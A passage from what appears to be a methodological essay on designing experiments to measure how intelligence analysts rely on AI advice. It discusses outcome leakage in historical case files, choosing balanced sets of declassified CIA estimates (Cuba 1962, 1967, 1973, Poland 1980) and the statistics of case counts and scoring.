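Disguise is a more promising approach, since a model that does not connect the file with the real event cannot recall the ending from its training. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) automated this in *SocietyBench* for five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. Their software replaces every name and shifts all the dates by the same random amount, up to 180 days, which preserves the intervals between events. Three models then try to identify the event. If any model names it, the software rejects the event. If they identify only the kind of event, the software removes more clues and tries again, for up to five rounds. A last step repairs any damage to the meaning.

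When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' scores for judging probabilities rose by only 1.0 point out of 100. The researchers conclude that the models were not relying on memorized identities. But the scores would also have barely changed if the models had recognized the events despite the disguise, or if some events were too recent for them to have learned the outcome.

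An experimenter could run the same comparison on a Cuba file. If the aid gives a 20% chance of missiles with the disguise and 90% without it, the disguise is blocking some leakage. If it gives 90% both times, the experimenter could remove most of the evidence and ask again. If it still gives 90% with only a few paragraphs of background left, that estimate is not coming from the file.

Asking a model to name the case is also useful, but the result depends on the prompt. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used AI to write fictional stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the people or places. GPT-5 identified the right event 93% of the time when told to read as a historian, but only 62% of the time as a literary critic and 45% as a "deep reader". Adding an author's name typical of the region raised the "deep reader" figure to 57%.

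These stories were meant to allude to the events, so a file written to conceal its source should be harder to identify. But a case file has to keep details that a story can drop, such as the number of divisions and the order in which reports arrived, and these could help the aid recognize the event. An experimenter should therefore ask the aid directly which historical event the file describes, and choose invented names that do not suggest a region.

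### A war after the models' training

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided the problem by using a war that began after the models' training cutoffs. They chose 11 moments in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, from February 27 to March 6, 2026, and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model received news published before the relevant moment and had to give a probability. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest when there were too many to fit in the model's input.

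The models' answers differed in ways that would be useful in a test of reliance. On February 27, the day before American and Israeli strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an argument that the size of the American deployment was itself creating pressure to attack. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. An analyst advised by either of these two models would have received a plausible argument that the strikes undercut the next day. A model trained on reports of the strikes would probably not have produced that argument.

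The design prevents the models from recalling the outcome, but it does not remove the researchers' hindsight. The researchers chose the moments partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly since the war began, so the questions may favor developments that turned out to matter.

Later news may also have slipped into the articles. Answering a question set on February 28, Claude mentions Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the researchers' timeline puts on March 3. A news site may have updated an article without changing its date. An experimenter who builds a file from web pages should use copies saved at the time.

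A recent war also lacks the main advantage of a declassified case, because most of the secret evidence has not been released and some answers are not final. Li, Li and Zhou counted an event as a "no" if it had not happened after at least a week, but acknowledged that it might still happen later. Such a case also works only for a while, because newer models' training data will include how the war went.

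### Models that have read only old text

Another option is to train a model from scratch on text from before the event. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of Polish text from before 1918, lists several such projects. The table shows which of the historical cases they could be used for.

| Model | Training cutoff | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | None |
| Talkie | 1930 | None |
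| Ranke-4B | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 | Pearl Harbor, with one of the earlier versions |
| ChronoGPT | Yearly versions, 1999 to 2024 | Iraq in October 2002, with the 2001 version |
| TiMaGPT | Yearly versions, 2011 to 2022 | Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, with the 2016 version |

None of these models fits Cuba or the Yom Kippur War. The training data for the latest version of Ranke-4B ends 16 years before the Cuban crisis, so the model has learned nothing about the arms race that followed, the Cuban revolution or the U-2. The experimenter would have to explain all of this in the file and would again have to choose what mattered.

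The other obstacle is quality. Talkie, one of the largest of these models, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while leading models learn from many trillions. Talkie can hold a conversation, but TiMaGPT can only continue a piece of text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes TypewriterLM's performance at understanding language as "reasonable", which is a low standard for an aid that has to weigh fifty conflicting reports. Analysts might reject the aid's advice because the writing is clumsy or old-fashioned, and the experiment would then show little about how they treat the AI they use at work.

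Even these models need checking for later knowledge. Talkie's makers avoided modern AI tools for converting scanned pages into text, because they can insert present-day facts. When Luo and colleagues taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they limited the training answers to vocabulary from historical documents. They also built a benchmark of 2,344 events that tests the model for both knowledge of the past and knowledge from after its cutoff. A similar test would be worth running on any date-limited model before using it as an aid.

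### How leakage distorts the results

Outcome leakage makes an aid look more reliable than it would be on live questions, so careless analysts can look better than careful ones. Suppose an aid is right on 95 of 100 historical yes-or-no questions because it has learned many of the outcomes, but would be right on only 60 of 100 comparable live questions. One analyst accepts all of its advice. Another checks the advice and rejects half of the wrong answers, but also a tenth of the right ones.

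| | Aid's right answers | Analyst who always accepts | Analyst who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 historical questions, with leakage | 95 | 95 | 88 |
| 100 live questions | 60 | 60 | 74 |

An agency that judged its analysts by the first row might train them to accept the aid's advice, which could lower their accuracy on live questions from 74% to 60%. The two reliance ratios would still distinguish the two analysts, but relative self-reliance would be calculated from at most five questions with wrong advice instead of 40.

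Leakage can also make good judgment look like under-reliance. If an aid given the Cuba file of September 19 puts the chance of missiles at 90%, a participant who checks its argument and sensibly stays at 20% will count as relying on it too little.

### Written advice or a live model

Advice written beforehand avoids most of these problems. The experimenter can compare every sentence with the file and remove anything that depends on later knowledge. The writer may still know the ending, but someone else can correct the text before any participant sees it. Prewritten advice is the best choice for a first experiment with a famous case.

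A live model gives the experimenter much less control over its mistakes. In SocietyBench, six models averaged 76.1 points on questions about events that did not happen, but only 60.3 on events that did. If a live aid shows the same pattern, most of its wrong advice will be false reassurance. Participants who distrust reassurance will then seem good at spotting errors, although they might accept a false alarm as readily as anyone else.

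But an experiment with fixed written advice doesn't let analysts question the AI. At work, an analyst who doubts a claim can ask the AI for its source or for the best opposing argument, and the reply may settle whether the analyst accepts the claim. The soldiers who worked on the Khan Shaykhun articles could use AI to search and question their material, which made their task more realistic but meant the experimenters could not choose which answers the AI got wrong.

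A compromise is to give a live model the disguised file and an answer to defend, randomly chosen to be right or wrong, and let participants question it freely. This would need a trial run, since a model that has learned the outcome might defend the wrong answer weakly or concede too easily. The experimenter could test for this by having the model also defend both answers in an invented case, where it has no outcome to recall, and comparing how often it concedes in each case.

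Any live model also lets a participant ask which real crisis the file describes. If the model answers correctly, the disguise fails. The experimenter can tell the model to refuse, but a participant might ask for similar historical cases instead, which is a sensible question for an analyst. Blocking such questions would make the aid less useful than the one analysts use at work, but allowing them could reveal the case.

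The experimenter should therefore save every conversation and report separately on participants whose aid named the case, along with those who recognized it themselves. If the aid named the case, the participant's first answer is still usable because it was given before the participant could question the aid. The final answer may show only that the participant remembered how the crisis ended.

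## Choosing a set of cases and scoring it

After dealing with recognition, hindsight and outcome leakage, an experimenter still has to decide which cases to use and how many. Cuba, the Yom Kippur War and Iraq are the obvious cases to start with, because investigators have already done much of the archival work.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Iraq's weapons, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Will Soviet medium- or intermediate-range missiles be in Cuba before the end of the year? | Will Egypt or Syria begin an all-out attack by October 12? | Several, such as whether Iraq wants the aluminum tubes for centrifuges |
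| Cut-off date | September 19 | Evening of October 5 | Start of October |
| What is settled | The missiles were there | The attack came on October 6 | The tubes were for rockets, and Iraq had no substantial chemical or biological stocks |
| What is disputed | Whether the estimate was reasonable | Who was to blame for the late warning, and whether Marwan was loyal | Whether better analysis would have changed the answer, and how much politics mattered |
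| Likely recognition | High, especially among CIA analysts, who may study it in training | Very high in Israel, lower elsewhere | Very high, and the tubes alone may give it away |
| Public record | Fullest on what analysts had read and when | Patchy, with most intercepts still secret | Full on the analysts' arguments, thinner on the original reports |

The entries on recognition are guesses until someone shows the disguised files to a trial group. Cuba would probably make the best single file, because its answer is beyond dispute and the record shows when most reports arrived.

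### How rejecting everything can win

All three cases are famous because the agencies got them wrong. If the aid repeats the agencies' original estimates, a participant who rejects all its advice without reading any files will be right about Cuba, the 1973 attack and six of the seven Iraq claims. Working analysts could easily think of this strategy, because they know that most case studies are about failures.

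Adding cases in which the aid is right removes that shortcut but can leave another. The table shows the number of right answers out of ten for three invented sets of cases, in which participants judge whether an attack is coming. The participant in the last row reads the files and judges the advice correctly four times in five.

| How the participant answers | Ten attacks the aid missed | Five missed attacks, five the aid predicted | Three missed attacks, two predicted attacks, two false alarms, three correct reassurances |
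|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects the advice | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Always accepts the advice | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always answers "attack" | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Reads and judges | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first set, the only participant who reads the files scores lower than two who don't. In the second set, always rejecting the advice no longer beats reading the files, but always expecting the worst still earns full marks. Reading the files beats every shortcut only in the third set, which requires all four kinds of advice. A set of 12 cases could have three of each.

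An agency would not want to keep an aid that is wrong half the time. If an aid is right 90% of the time, someone who always accepts its advice will be too, while the participant in the last row will still be right only 80% of the time. The balanced set is therefore useful for measuring the two reliance ratios, but an agency should not rank its analysts by their total scores on it.

### Checking the successes

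The CIA's forecasts of the June 1967 war are the best-known candidates for correct advice. That May, Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel attacked on June 5 and had won by June 10. Robarge (2005), in *CIA Analysis of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, credits the agency with correctly predicting the war's timing, duration and outcome. In its own account, the DIA goes further and claims that the main assessment correctly gave the days the war would begin and end.

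The published text does not support that claim. The CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* (May 26, 1967) gave no date for the start of a war and estimated only that Israeli armor could breach Egypt's lines in Sinai "within several days". Early drafts had allowed seven to nine days for reaching the Suez Canal. *Middle East Collection Capabilities*, a briefing that CIA director Helms drafted that June, explains that the analysts had to be less specific to get other offices to agree. The warning about timing came separately, after Helms met an Israeli official on June 1.

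A second memorandum from May 26, CIA's *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (1967), is more useful for a test. The estimators were inclined to think that Israel would feel compelled to fight unless the United States and other powers reopened the strait. They also thought Soviet forces would stay out, although Moscow might threaten to use its bombers and missiles. Both judgments were right, and Moscow threatened military action on June 10. The memorandum could therefore supply both a correct warning and a correct reassurance. The experimenter would have to add deadlines to these judgments and leave out the prediction that an attack would bring Israel "heavy losses", which is too vague to score.

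The file could also include a question about who would win. The day before these memoranda, Washington received an Israeli intelligence estimate that the Arab armies badly outgunned Israel. The CIA's estimators thought the estimate was probably a ploy to obtain weapons and political support. The Israeli estimate would be a good basis for the aid's wrong advice because it gives participants a real argument from a source that appears to be expert.

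But the 1967 war may have been easier to analyze than Cuba. Robarge attributes the success partly to a clear question, hard data on weapons and a crisis that lasted only about three weeks. If the aid is right on the easy cases and wrong on the hard ones, participants can score well by trusting it whenever the file seems straightforward. To prevent this, the experimenter could have a separate group answer every question without an aid, then choose cases so that those with right advice are about as difficult as those with wrong advice.

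The same agencies also misjudged the same conflict that spring. They wrote in an estimate, which the CIA director submitted on April 13, that "the chances are good" that fear of great-power intervention would prevent either side from resorting to force. War began less than eight weeks later. Participants given files from April and May 1967 would see wrong advice and then right advice about the same countries, so they could not succeed by deciding once whether to trust the aid.

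The Egyptian front in 1973 offers another such pair. In CIA's *Middle East Military Situation* (1973), dated May 5, analysts doubted that Sadat would attempt a major operation within six weeks. He did not attempt one, so this reassurance was right, unlike the one in October. The six-week deadline also makes it unusually easy to score.

False alarms are harder to find, since a warning may prevent the event it predicts. Poland in 1980 is a promising case. On September 8, CIA analysts wrote in *The Prospects for Soviet Military Intervention in Poland* (1980) that they did not think Moscow was seriously considering an invasion. Eleven days later, CIA's *Polish Trends and Soviet Union Perceptions and Reactions* (1980), an alert to the National Security Council, warned that Soviet leaders were preparing to intervene if the situation was not brought under control. They never did. The Polish regime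 itself crushed the Solidarity movement in December 1981, as MacEachin recounts in *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980*.

The September warning was conditional, so the lack of an invasion does not prove it wrong. The experimenter would have to turn it into a flat prediction, such as "Soviet forces will intervene in Poland by November 30", and state that the wording is new. That deadline also excludes a later CIA alert, issued on December 2, which is harder to score. After that alert, President Jimmy Carter sent Moscow a private message and the White House publicly warned of the buildup, according to the State Department. Przystanek Historia's *Deterrence through publicising* examines whether Carter's government stopped the crisis by exposing Soviet plans. If so, the December alert helped prevent an invasion but would look like a false alarm because none occurred.

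| Source of the advice | Kind of advice | Possible question | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of May 26, 1967 | Correct warning | Will Israel and Egypt be at war by June 30? | Add a deadline |
| Memorandum of May 26, 1967 | Correct reassurance | If they go to war by June 30, will Soviet forces join the fighting? | Define "join" to exclude threats and supplies |
| Memorandum of May 5, 1973 | Correct reassurance | Will Egypt begin a major operation by June 16? | Define "major" |
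| Estimate of April 13, 1967 | False reassurance | Will Israel be at war with an Arab state by June 30? | Add a deadline |
| Alert of September 19, 1980 | False alarm | Will Soviet forces intervene in Poland by November 30? | Remove the condition |

### Ordinary estimates and why the agencies stopped checking them

Choosing successes by hand also introduces bias, because people remember intelligence triumphs for much the same reason they remember disasters. Ordinary assessments are a better source, and American agencies once reviewed them systematically.

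From 1952 the agencies wrote "postmortems" on their estimates, which identified gaps in collection and research. In 1955 they also began to check whether the judgments in the estimates were right, in reports called "validity studies". Over about seven years they produced roughly 150 of these studies, covering most of the estimates from that period. The reviewers found the main conclusions of most estimates sound, but they gave no percentages, and no declassified record shows a standard method for deciding what counted as valid.

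Some of the estimates they checked concerned events that few participants would now recognize. In 1956, for example, the agencies wrongly saw a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months, but correctly judged that Francisco Franco could hold on to power in Spain. An experimenter would still need the reports behind each estimate, which are harder to find than the estimates themselves.

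In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history of efforts to improve American analysis, Marchio includes these reviews among the "limited and intermittent" measures from before the 1970s. They probably ended in late 1962. As of 2016 the government had not declassified any memorandum explaining why, but Sherman Kent later wrote that his office had been dismayed by the quality of its own studies and relieved to see them lapse.

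*On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a 1969 article by Kent's former deputy, Abbot Smith, gives the likely reasons. A full count would have to cover at least 25,000 judgments. Smith guessed that the great majority were correct, but mainly because they were easy, so a high score would be weak evidence of skill. Many others could never be checked. Some described what would happen if the United States took a step that it never took. Others were close enough to be arguable. If the agencies predict 500 Soviet missiles and there turn out to be 510, few people would call that an error, but nobody has said how large the difference must be to count as one.

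These are good objections to grading an entire agency, but most of them do not apply to an experiment that needs only a dozen clear questions, because the experimenter can discard the easy judgments and the uncheckable ones. Several of Smith's own examples might be usable. In March 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit by the end of the year, and Sputnik went up in October. They also overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have ready around 1961, which would count as a false alarm. The Sputnik estimate has a weakness because "could" describes an ability, so the estimate might have been right even if the Soviets had launched nothing.

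CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972) reviews the estimates office's work from 1967, concentrating on the 20 or so papers that seemed most important out of 67 formal estimates and more than 80 memoranda. It found that the agencies had been right to expect China to hold together through the Cultural Revolution. But in November 1967, two months before North Vietnam launched the Tet offensive, they had described it as resigned to a long war of attrition. Some forecasts depended on events that had not yet happened by the time of the review, including one about what would follow the death of Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia.

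The reviewers also quoted the April 1967 estimate on the Middle East, but their quotation is milder than the wording above: fear of great-power intervention had had "a sobering effect" and would probably continue to. Both sentences may come from the same document, but an experimenter who took the advice from the review would give participants a weaker claim than one who took it from the estimate's conclusions. This is another reason to consult the originals.

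Larger collections now make it possible to choose cases at random. One former CIA director began declassifying every National Intelligence Estimate on the Soviet Union, believing that the record was the best defense of the agency's work. A full release could show this better than a selection. The National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005) contains 174 documents. All of them are on the accompanying discs, and 38 are also in the printed volume, in whole or in part. An experimenter should draw cases from all 174, because the editors picked the 38 knowing how the war ended.

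The experimenter could number the documents, read them in random order and keep each one that contains an important judgment with a settled answer, sorting them into the four groups (correct warning, false alarm, correct reassurance and false reassurance) until every group was full. This would take patience, because many forecasts never get a settled answer. When the agencies kept score of their political forecasts for a year in the 1970s, half of the events were never resolved. The experimenter should also publish the list of rejected documents so readers can see whether the remaining questions are unusually easy or mostly about weapons.

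The cases where the aid is right and the cases where it is wrong also both need to include questions about facts and questions about future events. Gregory Treverton calls these puzzles and mysteries in his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011). If the aid were right on every puzzle and wrong on every mystery, the experiment could not separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of an uncertain future.

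### A hundred analysts and one case

If every participant gets the same advice, a single case can supply only one of the two ratios. For example, if the aid's advice is always that no missiles are coming to Cuba, nobody receives the correct advice needed to calculate relative AI reliance. Giving a random half of the participants the opposite advice allows one case to supply both ratios.

A study in which a hundred participants read the Cuba file has still tested only one case. Perhaps 60% of them reject the wrong advice. The figure might have been 40% for Poland and 80% for Algeria, because one wrong argument was more persuasive or one file had clearer evidence against it. Recruiting another hundred people for the Cuba file would make the estimate for Cuba more precise, but it would not show how much cases differ.

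The table uses invented but plausible figures. On average, people reject wrong advice 60% of the time. The standard deviation of this rate (a measure of typical spread) is 15 percentage points across cases and 20 across people. Everyone completes every case, starting each one with the right answer and then receiving wrong advice. The margin of error is the range that should contain the true average about 95% of the time.

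| Participants | Cases | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±31 |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±30 |
| 100 | 4 | ±16 |
| 30 | 12 | ±12 |
| 100 | 12 | ±10 |

Thirty people working through 12 cases give a far better estimate than a thousand people working on one. The variance of the estimate is the sum of three terms: the variance between cases divided by the number of cases, the variance between people divided by the number of people, and the remaining chance variation divided by the total number of answers. With one case, the first term stays the same however many people take part. The experimenter also could not calculate the margin of error from the results, because one case gives no information about the variance between cases. A common mistake is to leave out the first term, which would make the margin for a hundred people on one case appear to be about nine points instead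 of 31.

Few working analysts could spare the six hours needed to read 12 files at half an hour each, but they do not all need to read every file. If 90 people each read four files, so that 30 people read each file, the margin is still about ten points and each person works for two hours. A real test would need more people, because some will recognize a case and many will start with the wrong answer or receive correct advice.

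A comparison between two groups needs fewer cases. If the experimenter wants to know whether a warning label on the aid reduces over-reliance, both groups can read the same files, so much of the difference between cases cancels out. But the label may help on some cases but not others, so one case is still too few to support a general claim. Related questions also provide less evidence than separate cases. The seven Iraq claims share a country and a set of sources, and the two files from spring 1967 share a conflict, so the analysis should group them.

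Twelve cases would be a sensible minimum for a first experiment, with right and wrong AI advice randomly assigned within each case. Three famous failures would be enough to test the materials, but not to estimate how much analysts rely on AI in general.

### What to do with a disputed verdict

The main score should be the two ratios, calculated only from questions about settled facts and events. The experimenter should drop any question if informed people still dispute its answer.

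This scoring does not account for advice that was reasonable but turned out wrong. Smith imagined a better-worded Cuba estimate that called the missiles unlikely but urged Washington to prepare for them anyway, and supposed that a scorer would still mark it wrong. A second set of scores can address this by measuring whether participants reached the conclusion the evidence supported. When commissions and scholars disagree about which conclusion that was, the experimenter should calculate the result separately under each view.

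Suppose two groups read the Iraq file and are asked whether Iraq has at least 100 tons of chemical agent. In each group, 60 people first answer "no" and then read advice to answer "yes". Of those 60, 24 switch to "yes" in the group that sees only the advice, and 12 switch in the group that also sees a warning label.

| Answer key | What the ratio measures | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
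| Settled fact: Iraq did not have the 100 tons | Holding firm against wrong advice | 36/60 = 60% | 48/60 = 80% |
| WMD Commission, read as meaning that the evidence supported "no" | Holding firm against wrong advice | 36/60 = 60% | 48/60 = 80% |
| Jervis, read as meaning that the evidence supported "yes" | Accepting right advice | 24/60 = 40% | 12/60 = 20% |

The label reduced over-reliance under the first two keys but worsened under-reliance under the third, even though the participants' behavior was the same in all three. The experimenter should not average the three results, because no commission or scholar holds the average view. Instead, the experimenter should report the first row as the main finding and the other two beside it, noting that neither the commission nor Jervis gave a probability.

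The other cases can help to interpret such a reversal. If the label also makes people reject more of the correct advice about Israel in 1967 and Egypt in May 1973, where the answers are settled, it has probably made them more suspicious of all the aid's advice. If they accept that correct advice as often as before, the label is helping them to tell good advice from bad, at least on those cases.

The experimenter should also recalculate the main score with each case left out in turn. If the label's benefit disappears without the Iraq case, the result depends on that case, and another set of cases would be needed to learn whether it holds more widely.
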